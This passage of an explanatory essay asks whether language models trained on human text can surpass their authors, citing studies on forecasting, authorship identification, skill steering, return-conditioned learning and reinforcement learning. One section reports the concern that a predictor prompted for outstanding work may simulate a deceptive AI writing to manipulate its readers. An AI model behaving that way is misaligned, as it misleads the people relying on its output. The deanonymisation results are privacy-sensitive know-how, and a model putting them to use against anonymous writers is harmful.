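For a separate study of emotions and gender, *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5's forecasts. GPT-4 matched the experts as a group, which is harder than matching a typical expert, but a difference of 0.02 is no evidence that it was better.

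Tests without human forecasts provide less evidence about a ceiling. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 economics experiments, with lower accuracy on topics such as ethnicity and social norms. The experiments came from well-known papers, so the models may have recalled some of the results. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o played characters who discussed foreign-policy decisions in groups. The simulated and human effects had the same direction in five of six comparisons, but coin flips would match at least five about 11% of the time.

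### Naming the author of a text

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that working out exactly who is speaking can be harder than being that person. Some assistants can now identify thousands of writers from their text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, list of suspects or samples of anyone's writing. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews from the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public.

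The model gave the correct username for 31% of recent Reddit comments. The figure was 69% for users with more than 500 posts and comments in the same forum over the previous year. The model usually did better on longer texts, identifying 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000.

The subject of a text helps a model identify who wrote it. The researchers tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 34 new papers on language processing. It could name an author for 12% of the papers from five keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. Citations also help identify reviewers. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 80% of published reviews that cited the reviewer's own work, compared with 17% of the others.

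Success depended heavily on how well the model already knew the writer. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 to rate its familiarity with each Reddit account from the username alone, then varied how much reasoning it did before naming an author:

| Familiarity with the account | Accuracy at low reasoning effort | Accuracy at maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0% | 7.7% |
| A little familiar | 8.0% | 38.2% |
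| Moderately familiar | 69.7% | 84.9% |
| Very familiar | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Reasoning helped most when the model knew something about the writer but could not recognise the text at once, and it rarely made up for knowing almost nothing about the writer. Identifying authors therefore takes a very large memory and some inference, but not new ideas. The study compares models with each other, so it doesn't show how many authors a well-read person could name. But the conference reviews alone had 3,342 authors, probably more than any one person could learn to recognise by their writing.

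The models are all post-trained assistants, so the results don't show how much of the ability their base models already had. The link with familiarity suggests that much of the necessary knowledge came from pretraining.

The same knowledge can help a model write in someone's voice. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a username and the name of a forum, and had it write two comments in that user's style. They then asked Opus 5.5 who had written them. It named the intended user from at least one imitation for 45% of the 166 accounts that it knew well and had identified from real comments. It never did so for accounts that it neither knew nor had identified. The same model wrote and judged the comments, so they might not have convinced a person who knew the user.

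## Whether a character can use everything the predictor knows

A model that can recognise a writer from a single text has also learned a good deal about the mistakes that writer makes. To imitate the writer convincingly, it has to make those mistakes too. A predictor could therefore be more capable than every author in its training text and still produce characters no more capable than those authors.

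### The actress and the forum

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays you. If she knows you well enough, she can guess your mistakes and reproduce them without being as error-prone as you are. Yudkowsky concludes that weak characters are no evidence of a weak predictor. But the comparison also supports the view that characters are capped at human authors' ability, because the audience hears only what you would have said, however clever the actress is.

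Suppose 70% of the replies to a common question on a forum give the same wrong answer. The predictor has learned the right answer from textbooks. When it continues a thread on this forum, it still minimizes its loss by matching the error rate, as with the chess player's blunders, so it gives the wrong answer a probability of 70%. The character is then wrong 70% of the time when sampling at temperature 1, and every time at a temperature close to zero.

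A prompt can make the right answer more likely by changing who is speaking. If a fifth of the posters are specialists, and they are right 80% of the time, a prompt that makes clear a specialist is replying raises the probability of the right answer from 30% to 80%. Sampling at a low temperature then raises it to nearly 100%.

A prompt can also change what the speaker has seen. A teacher who would guess wrong on a forum may look up the right answer before printing it in an answer key. Similarly, a scientist writing the results section of a paper has already seen the results. Suppose a prompt gives the introduction and methods of a new study, and the predictor gives the true result a probability of 80%, while experts would guess it 60% of the time. Sampled results sections will then contain the true result 80% of the time, more often than experts would guess it, even though the scientist in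 the text is an ordinary one who reports what the instruments showed.

This works only for questions that someone could plausibly have answered by observation. Measurement can't produce the proof of a new theorem, so a text containing the proof needs an author who could have thought of it. An invented results section also gives the reader no reasons for the result beyond invented data.

### Asking what a wiser person would do

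Ilya Sutskever proposed a more direct method in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel suggested that next-token prediction might only match human performance. Sutskever replied that one could ask a good enough network what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. He said that perhaps no such person exists, but the network could probably extrapolate how that person would behave.

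Patel asked where the network would get such insight, and Sutskever answered that it would come from the data of regular people. He argued that to predict their words well, a network has to learn how their thoughts, feelings and ideas lead to what they do. It could then guess what someone with a different combination of characteristics would do, including someone with far greater mental ability than anyone alive. He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

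The forum shows how the writing of ordinary people could contain such insight. Suppose that each step up in skill multiplies the odds of a right answer by six, both on the familiar question and on a harder one:

| Who replies | Right on the familiar question | Right on the harder question |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 10% | 1% |
| Regulars | 40% | 6% |
| Specialists | 80% | 27% |
| An imagined poster one step above the specialists | 96% | 69% |

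Most specialists get the harder question wrong. If they mostly make the same mistake, asking for a specialist at a low temperature gives the wrong answer every time. But the right answer becomes more common as skill rises, and a network that continued this trend would be right 69% of the time, far more often than any group it learned from. It might not need to solve the question, because it could identify the right answer from the trend. If nobody in the training text gives the right answer, though, there is no trend to continue, and the predictor would have to work out the answer some other way. Continuing the trend can also give a wrong answer, since some mistakes are more common among experts than among beginners.

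The training loss does not make a network continue the trend, because nobody one step above the specialists has ever posted on the forum. The objection to the novelist's fictional genius applies here too, because the most likely continuation of Sutskever's prompt is a human's guess at what a very wise person would say.

Hubinger and colleagues describe an experiment with GPT-3.5 that fits the objection. They gave the model the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", where alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The model generated a statement that there is no single solution. They then changed the heading to present the text as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group. The model generated an announcement of a full solution and a list of what the report would cover, but there was no sign of an actual solution. Hubinger and colleagues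 point out that one can't tell whether such a text is the model's best attempt.

Sutskever's proposal depends on how well networks generalise. In Patel's November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises for programming contests for 10,000 hours and masters every known technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. He also said that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, but understands what they do know more deeply.

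Working out what someone wiser than every known author would do requires difficult generalisation, so this weakness counts against the 2023 proposal. However, Sutskever was describing the models of 2025, which had also been trained with reinforcement learning, and he suggested that this training might have made them too narrowly focused. His remarks therefore don't rule out a better predictor doing what he proposed.

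### Changing a chess model's estimate of skill

Changing a chess network's internal activity can make it simulate a stronger player, without a prompt asking for one. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained networks of 25 million and 50 million parameters to predict the next text character in 16 million Lichess games.

Estimating the players' skill helps a network predict their moves. Karvonen used a linear probe to test whether the networks had learned to do this. The probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as its input. It distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy in the larger network, compared with 69.3% in an untrained network.

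Karvonen then averaged the network's activity over 2,000 games between strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak ones. The difference is a skill vector, p, which one can add to the network's activity, x, as it plays:

x′ = x + αp

α sets the size of the change. A positive α makes the network predict moves as if the players were strong, and a negative one as if they were weak. The larger network played thousands of games this way against the weakest level of Stockfish. The table gives its scores, with a draw counting as half a win.

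| Starting position | Vector subtracted | No change | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 11.9% | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| After 20 random moves | 5.9% | 16.7% | 43.2% |

After 20 random moves, a chess game looks like one between beginners, and the probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. The unchanged network was apparently predicting weak moves when it was capable of better ones. The vector recovered much of this ability without further training, which is good evidence that a predictor's characters can be weaker than the predictor.

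In games from the normal starting position, the network had little hidden ability that could be recovered. By the usual rating formula, adding the vector raised the network's rating by about 23 points, while subtracting it lowered the rating by about 490. Making the vector much larger didn't help, because the network began to produce illegal moves and random characters.

The strengthened network did not surpass the players it learned from. It scored 72.3% against the weakest level of Stockfish, which Karvonen puts at about 1300, and that corresponds to a rating of about 1470, below the training games' average of 1690. Karvonen suggests that the vector had little effect on normal games because the network was already predicting players stronger than itself. A more informative test would add a skill vector to a network like ChessFormer 1000, which already beats everyone it learned from at a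 low temperature, and measure whether it improves further.

### Asking for a higher score than anyone got

Another approach is to write the level of success into the training data. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained networks on records of video games and simulated robots. At each step, a record gives the situation, the action and the return-to-go, which is the total reward still to come:

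R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

The network learns to predict each action from everything before it, including the return-to-go (the total reward still to come), so it learns how players act both in runs that end well and in runs that end badly. To use it, a person enters the return they want, lets the network act, subtracts the reward it just earned from that return, and repeats. This is like training a model on essays that each begin with their mark, then asking it for an essay with a higher mark than any of them received.

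In one test, an agent had to pick up a key in the first room, cross an empty room and reach a door in the third. All the training runs consisted of random actions:

| Training runs | Random actions | Imitating all runs | Imitating only successful runs | Asking for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1% | 1.4% | 69.9% | 71.8% |
| 10,000 | 3.1% | 1.6% | 95.1% | 94.6% |

A player trained on records of almost constant failure nearly always succeeded when asked for success. But a network that imitated only the successful runs did equally well. The request therefore picked out the good examples from a mixed collection, as the prompt for a specialist on the forum did.

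Chen and colleagues also report that on the Atari game Seaquest, they could prompt the network with returns above the highest in its training data, which they take as evidence that it can sometimes extrapolate. But the network played very poorly, scoring 2.5 on a scale where a professional gamer scores 100. On another game, Qbert, it scored 15.4, slightly less than a network trained by plain imitation.

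Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, let the network choose the return to aim for. It first predicts how likely each return R is from the current situation, and then samples one according to the adjusted log-probability

log P(R) + κ(R − R_low)/(R_high − R_low)

Setting κ to 10, as they did, makes the highest possible return about 22,000 times more likely relative to the lowest. A return with a one-in-a-thousand chance may come up often, but one with a one-in-a-billion chance remains very unlikely, so the method favors returns that are high but still plausible. A single network that learned 41 Atari games this way reached 126% of human performance, while the play in its training data was at 101%. But that data came from a program at every stage of its learning, from beginner to expert, so a network could beat the data's overall level without beating the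 best play in it.

Asking for a high score can also select for luck instead of skill. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show why with the formula that an ideal network follows:

P(action | return) = P(action) × P(return | action) / P(return)

Suppose half the players take a guaranteed 0.9 points, and the other half take a gamble that gives 1 point one time in ten and nothing otherwise. Everyone who scored 1 point gambled, so a network asked for 1 point will always gamble and score 0.1 on average. More data doesn't help, as *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also explain with gambling examples. A prompt asking for the investor who made the most money last year has the same problem, since many of the biggest winners took large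 risks that happened to pay off.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove when such requests are safe to rely on. With unlimited data, an ideal network falls short of the requested return by at most

ε(1/α + 2)H²

where ε is the probability that an action has an unexpected result, α is the share of training runs that achieved the requested return, and H is the number of steps. If every action has a predictable result, ε is zero and the network achieves what the user asks for, provided that some run in the data achieved it too. If no run did, α is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. It doesn't rule out extrapolation to higher returns, but gives no reason to expect it.

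Success can also be too rare to learn from. In one of their examples, a network needs around 10^(H/2) runs of an H-step task before asking for a high return leads it to choose the right first move. For a 20-step task, that is ten billion runs. Methods that estimate the value of each step need far fewer, because they can combine the good parts of different runs. Asking for a high return does not generally combine them, even with unlimited data. If the same holds for text, a prompt for a brilliant 20-step argument may not make a network combine good steps from arguments that each failed at other steps.

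Later experiments found similar limits. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) reports that asking for higher returns generally helps within a reasonable range, but that extreme requests can make performance worse. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that networks in a series of simulated control tasks usually did better when asked for more than the highest return in the data. A request can improve performance without being met, so this doesn't mean the networks exceeded that return. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) reports that networks often underuse the requested return.

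Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, explain that models are especially unreliable at meeting requests near the edge of the data, where there are few examples to learn from. Their system, Doctor, generates several possible actions, estimates the value of each, and takes the one whose value is closest to the request, which brought results closer to what the user had asked for. However, Doctor learns to estimate these values from rewards through reinforcement learning, so its success goes beyond what predicting actions can achieve.

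### More people, more time and later dates

Characters of ordinary ability might also do superhuman work if there are enough of them or they have enough time. Suppose that a predictor simulates 100 people from the forum. About 30 of them will give the right answer to the familiar question, so a majority vote would still be wrong. But if they can check the answers, one correct reply is enough. If each character has a 5% chance of solving a hard problem, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

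1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

Characters from the same predictor may all miss the same idea, which would lower the group's chance of solving a problem. A simulated group is therefore most useful for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as factoring a number or proving a theorem.

There are two ways to give the characters more time. One is to ask the predictor for only the team's final report, which draws on whatever ability the predictor has beyond that of its characters. The other is to have the predictor write out all of the team's notes, calculations and discussions. Each step then needs only human ability, but the predictor has to produce an enormous amount of text without letting errors accumulate.

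Written reasoning gives the model more computation. Hubinger and colleagues point out that it also makes the text's author more likely to be a good reasoner. They hope careful prompts could produce anything a group of highly capable people could achieve in, say, five years under perfect conditions.

A prompt with a future date might even call for knowledge that people have not yet discovered. But Hubinger and colleagues think the models they tried mostly wrote what someone in the present would write under a false date. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" to mean the real present, even when the prompt set the text in the future. It often judged newspaper excerpts dated after 2022 to be fake but accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. It also missed obvious clues that an article was fake, such as snow in New York in July.

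This matters because, as Hubinger and colleagues explain, prompts about the present will not bring out a superhuman ability that no present-day author could plausibly have, even if the model has it. They suggest training models on texts in order of date, so that each new text really comes from the model's future. Another option is to label all training texts with their true dates and web addresses, so that a future date on a prompt is more convincing.

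### When the likeliest author is an AI

The more impressive a text is, the less likely it is that a human wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with chess. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game most likely came from exceptional human players, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. A predictor given the heading "an exceptionally strong chess game" should therefore assign different probabilities to human and computer players depending on the date.

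The same reasoning applies to research. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an AI wrote a text are

P(AI)/P(human) × P(quality | AI)/P(quality | human)

The table shows the probability of an AI author for three levels of quality. It assumes that capable AIs wrote either one in 10,000 or one in 100 of the texts of this kind:

| Quality of the text | Chance that a human text is this good | Chance that an AI text is this good | AI author, if AIs wrote 1 in 10,000 | AI author, if AIs wrote 1 in 100 |
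|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 | 0.05% | 5% |
| Outstanding | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4 | 2% | 72% |
| Almost beyond human ability | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 | 91% | 99.9% |

A user who asks for a good text will probably get a prediction of what a human author would write. As the user asks for better text, or as AI-written text becomes more common, the predictor increasingly switches to predicting an AI author. Hubinger and colleagues found a simple case of this when they had GPT-3.5 write an article about the future of AI and then asked it who the author was. It answered that the author was an AI writer. They note, however, that the model's further training may have made this answer more likely.

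An AI author could give a character superhuman ability, up to the limit of what the predictor can produce. But the prompt specifies only the quality of the text, not the author's aims. A predictor asked for a complete solution to AI alignment might infer that the most likely author is a deceptive AI that wants to manipulate its readers, and then produce its prediction of what such an AI would write. Hubinger and colleagues warn that this could happen even if no such AI has ever existed. The predictor doesn't have to be superintelligent for its advice to be dangerous, because a human expert doing their best to write as a hostile superintelligence would also give dangerous advice.

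This problem limits how far a user can extend a simulated project. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of one in 10,000 to the explanation that a powerful AI already exists and can fake anything in the prompt. It will rate this explanation as more likely than any human one with a lower probability. Now suppose a user takes a year of simulated research and starts a new run in which it all appeared overnight. If people would produce such a sudden leap only one time in 100, then after two leaps the human explanation has a probability of one in 10,000, the same as the AI explanation. Hubinger and colleagues therefore advise against feeding the results of one run into the next.

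They suggest running many short projects in parallel instead, each plausible by itself. This also carries a risk. If each run independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of predicting a deceptive AI, the chance that at least one of 1,000 runs does so is 63%. The risk grows more slowly if the runs tend to predict the same kind of author.

Hubinger and colleagues discuss several ways to make a human author more likely, such as removing AI-written text from the training data or describing a world in which a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. None of these can rule out an AI that already exists and fakes the evidence. They also recommend asking for no more than the model can do. One could try increasingly ambitious prompts, measure the quality of the results, and stop when the quality no longer improves. Beyond that point, a more ambitious prompt makes an AI author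 more likely without producing better work. Even with these precautions, they expect safe prompts to produce nothing beyond what some conceivable group of humans could do.

The prompts for today's assistants usually make it clear that an AI is speaking, so accurate prediction does not require limiting the assistant to human ability. This alone does not make the assistant superhuman, because novelists invented many of the AIs in the training text, and the AI-written portion came from earlier, mostly weaker models. A faithful predictor would give the assistant the abilities and aims that the training text makes likely for an AI.

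## What reinforcement learning adds to prediction

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to reward an assistant for correct answers, so its abilities don't depend only on what the training text makes likely. Some people conclude that the ceiling claim is now only of academic interest. One reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* took this view, but still recommended the question about pure text predictors as practice for harder ones. The use of reinforcement learning has grown since then. In 2025, Sutskever told Patel that, going by what people said on Twitter, companies were using more computing power for it than for pretraining. Reinforcement learning needs so much because the model has to write out long attempts and learns relatively little from each.

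Assistants now surpass human authors in some fields. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude got far ahead of him near the end. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

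Nobody who wrote Claude's training text had found this proof, so assistants are not capped at those people's ability, at least in mathematics. But the proof doesn't show which stage of training supplied the ability, because Claude learned from a vast amount of text, went through post-training, and then worked with a mathematician. A base model's characters might already surpass human authors if most of the ability came from pretraining, but the cap could still apply to base models if the ability came from rewards.

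### How rewards change a predictor

In one common method, called GRPO, the model answers the same question several times and a program checks each answer. A correct answer gets a reward r of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. Each answer then receives the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the answers to that question. If one answer in eight is correct, it scores +2.65 and each wrong one scores −0.38. Training makes the tokens in answers with positive scores more likely and the tokens in the others less likely.

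Reinforcement learning can correct errors that a lower temperature makes worse, such as the wrong answer that most replies gave on the imagined forum. Rewarding the right answer makes the model more likely to give it, even though fewer replies did.

However, the model must sometimes give the right answer. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the question. An answer with a 1% chance per attempt turns up in about 8% of groups of eight, but one with a one-in-a-million chance turns up in about one group in 125,000, so training may never find it.

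### Comparing models over many attempts

Researchers disagree about whether this process creates new abilities or only draws out ones the base model already had. They often test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 1% success rate therefore has a pass@100 of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. In practice, researchers draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain at least one of them:

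pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so pass@2 is 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The reinforcement-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128 attempts per problem.

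The table follows Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller base model, as it trained on 2,000 competition problems. The researchers kept another 821 for testing.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
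| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training more than quadrupled the model's first-attempt success rate on the problems it practised, but slightly reduced the number of problems it could solve at all. This can happen when training makes the model concentrate on one approach. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and the reinforced model solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. With one attempt on each problem, the reinforced model averages 45% and the base model 5%. With 100 attempts on each, the reinforced model averages 50% and the base model 99%.

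The decline in pass@256 is less certain than the lack of improvement. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, and one, Reinforce++, ended slightly above the base model on both sets of problems.

They also checked which problems each model could solve. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 and the reinforced model solved 19, all among those 23. On a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the reinforced model solved 20, including one the starting model had not solved.

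Lucky guesses could inflate these results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and for five of six on AIME.

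Even valid-looking solutions can involve some luck. One of the two AIME solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct uses a sound method but makes two arithmetic errors that cancel. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The programming results are more reliable, because a program that passes many tests is very unlikely to have been a lucky guess.

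A second test measured how predictable the reinforced model's reasoning was to the base model. On two AIME problems, the reinforced model's solutions were about as predictable as the more likely of the base model's own. Yue and colleagues conclude that the reinforced model's reasoning was already within the base model's range. By contrast, a distilled model, which had learned to predict a stronger model's written reasoning, outperformed its base model at every number of attempts they tried.

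Later work on a smaller model reached a similar conclusion about short training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 GSM8K problems that a base model got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but got right after reinforcement learning. The base model solved an average of 23.5% of them in a single attempt, and all 29 within 64 attempts. The study attributes most of the gain from short training to better formatting and structure, but says longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

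### What a rare success shows

The ceiling claim is less plausible if reinforcement learning only draws out existing abilities. In that case, any superhuman work by an assistant would have been within reach of its base model, whose samples would occasionally surpass everyone who wrote the training text. The claim is more plausible if reinforcement learning creates abilities that the base model lacked. Yue and colleagues' results don't settle whether the ceiling exists, since people had already solved all the problems they used.

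Suppose a base model proves an open theorem once in every 1,000 attempts. One of its characters has then done what no author could, so human ability is not a strict cap. But a user who reads a few samples will almost certainly see only failures, and even a user who reads them all may not recognise the valid proof. With a proof checker, 5,000 attempts would give a 99% chance of finding a valid proof. The same rare ability might be useless in medicine or politics, where no program can check an answer.

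When a model writes a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts and a checker picks it out, the success is due almost entirely to the model. Random typing would also produce a proof eventually, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would produce a particular proof of 100 tokens only about once in 10⁴⁷⁰ attempts. Even if the proof could be written in many ways, random typing would still succeed far less often than the model.

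Language models give every sequence of tokens at least a tiny probability, so a base model could in principle produce any answer. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026), Li and Liu therefore ask what it can produce with a realistic amount of sampling and search. Training draws out an ability if it makes answers the model could already reach this way more common, and creates one if it brings new answers within reach.

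We can't tell from a sudden improvement which of these happened. Developers often penalise a model for moving away from its base model, and a factor β sets the strength of the penalty. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the ideal outcome of such training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). A correct answer that started with a one-in-a-million chance ends up with a 2% chance if β = 0.1, and a 99.8% chance if β = 0.05. The jump looks like a new ability but comes from reweighting an answer the model could already give. In practice, the model also has to produce the answer during training before it can be rewarded.

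### Evidence that rewards can build new procedures

Li and Liu describe some answers as lying behind a barrier of unlikely steps. Suppose a solution needs ten steps, and a base model takes each correctly 1% of the time. The model can produce every step, but it completes the solution only once in 10²⁰ attempts, too rarely to find by sampling. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 50%, the model completes the solution about once in 1,000 attempts. Rewarding those successes can then make the model solve the problem routinely.

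Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, observed something similar in an artificial language they designed. They trained a small network to predict chains of single-step rewrites, such as replacing "dff" with "b". Then they rewarded the network for reducing a long string to the single symbol it came from. The harder problems needed more steps than would fit in the network's 256-token output limit.

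With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 62.5% of the problems at the easiest of five levels and none of the 32 problems at the two hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at those two levels within 16 attempts. It had learned shortcuts that combine several rules. For example, if "ae" reduces to "c" and "bc" reduces to "a", a shortcut reduces "bae" directly to "a". No such shortcut appeared in pretraining, and the reward checked only the format and the final symbol.

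The researchers also trained a copy of the network by prediction alone, on its own successful attempts. This copy improved faster at first but then stopped improving. A successful attempt can contain an invalid step that did no harm, and a network trained to predict the whole attempt learns that step too. GRPO compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it makes steps that are more common in the failures less likely.

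What the network had learned in pretraining also mattered. When the researchers gave it about as many reductions but fewer in a row, it developed far fewer shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues say that reinforcement learning builds the procedures from ingredients that pretraining provides.

They repeated the experiment on logic circuits with Qwen3-4B, a language model about a hundred times larger. They first taught it invented symbols and single-step simplifications. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts per problem. The starting model rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts. The reinforced model also learned that "X or (Y xor Y)" simplifies to X, a shortcut nobody had shown it and training had never required. It applied the shortcut correctly in seven of nine circuits.

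These are good examples of new procedures, but the length limit created much of the difficulty. With a higher limit, the starting models might have solved some of the same problems by longer methods. Zero successes in 32,768 attempts is also compatible with an average success rate of up to about 1 in 11,000.

Other results depend on the task and the training method. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that training in stages took a model to a 100% success rate on a family of artificial puzzles designed to require new strategies. But *MATH-Beyond* (2025) found only modest gains from reinforcement learning on mathematics problems that the base models had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. Models that had learned from a stronger teacher model did better. The paper suggests that the base models could learn the necessary reasoning but had not found it through reinforcement learning.

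Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found both effects in chess. They trained networks of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. On easy puzzles, the rewards mostly strengthened correct moves the network already preferred. On hard puzzles, the rewards could also strengthen correct moves the network had almost never chosen, but they strengthened some wrong moves too.

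This may explain why pass@1 kept rising while pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger networks. In those networks, more pretraining often raised pass@16 more than using the same computing power for reinforcement learning. Networks that predicted human games better also reached higher scores after reinforcement learning. So even when reinforcement learning adds something new, the result depends heavily on how good the predictor was.

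### Unfamiliar ciphers and chess puzzles

Marks and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, one for and one against the view that post-training mostly draws out abilities a model already has. In the study supporting this view, Guo and colleagues found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are uncommon in pretraining text. If further training could easily teach any skill, a scheme's rarity in that text should not matter much.

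In the other study, Donoway and colleagues trained small pretrained models on difficult chess puzzles, and the models seemed to learn to solve them from scratch. The two findings are compatible, since some skills may be much easier to teach than others. Marks and colleagues call the general question "very poorly understood".

If new skills are as hard to add as the cipher result suggests, then an assistant's superhuman work probably relies on abilities its base model already had, which counts against the ceiling claim. But the chess result leaves open the possibility that a base model is limited to human ability and the assistant trained from it is not. Neither study shows a model surpassing people.

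One way to tell the two cases apart is to measure how much a model has to learn from its new training data. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define this amount as

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n × L

where ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i before it trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Suppose that two models start with a loss of 1 bit per answer and end at 0.1 bits after 1,000 examples. The first already has the ability and only needs ten examples to recognise the task, so it absorbs 10 × 0.9 = 9 bits. The second improves steadily throughout, so it absorbs about 1,000 × 0.45 = 450 bits. The two models look the same before and after training, but only the second had much to learn.

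*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that many abilities need little change to the network. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully trained one. Chess puzzles seem to need larger changes. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), a model solved 32.1% of puzzles after a small update, 38.8% after a larger one and 40.9% when every parameter could change. The paper takes this as a sign that the model had to acquire new knowledge, although the larger partial update scored only about two points below full training.

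### Systems that learned without human examples

AlphaGo began by imitating human games, but its successor AlphaZero started with random parameters and became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go entirely by playing against itself.

AlphaZero's training still involves prediction. In each position, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. The network then learns to predict those moves and the winner of the game. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to predict. ChessFormer 1000, by contrast, learned from a fixed collection of games by weak players.

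People can now study AlphaZero's play to improve their own. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes an experiment in which leading grandmasters tried to solve puzzles that illustrate concepts from AlphaZero, then saw the moves AlphaZero would have played. Each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles.

Self-play suits board games because even two beginners can finish a game, and one of them usually wins. A language model with random parameters would almost never write a correct solution, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. Yue and colleagues suggest that language models therefore need pretraining, and that pretraining may also limit what reinforcement learning adds. Pretraining makes correct answers common enough to reward, but it also keeps the model's attempts close to what it would already write.

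Sutskever told Patel that self-play had interested him because it can create models from computing power without data. He considers its traditional form too narrow because it develops only certain skills, such as negotiation and strategy. He sees related ideas in current training, for example in rewarding one model for finding mistakes in another's output.

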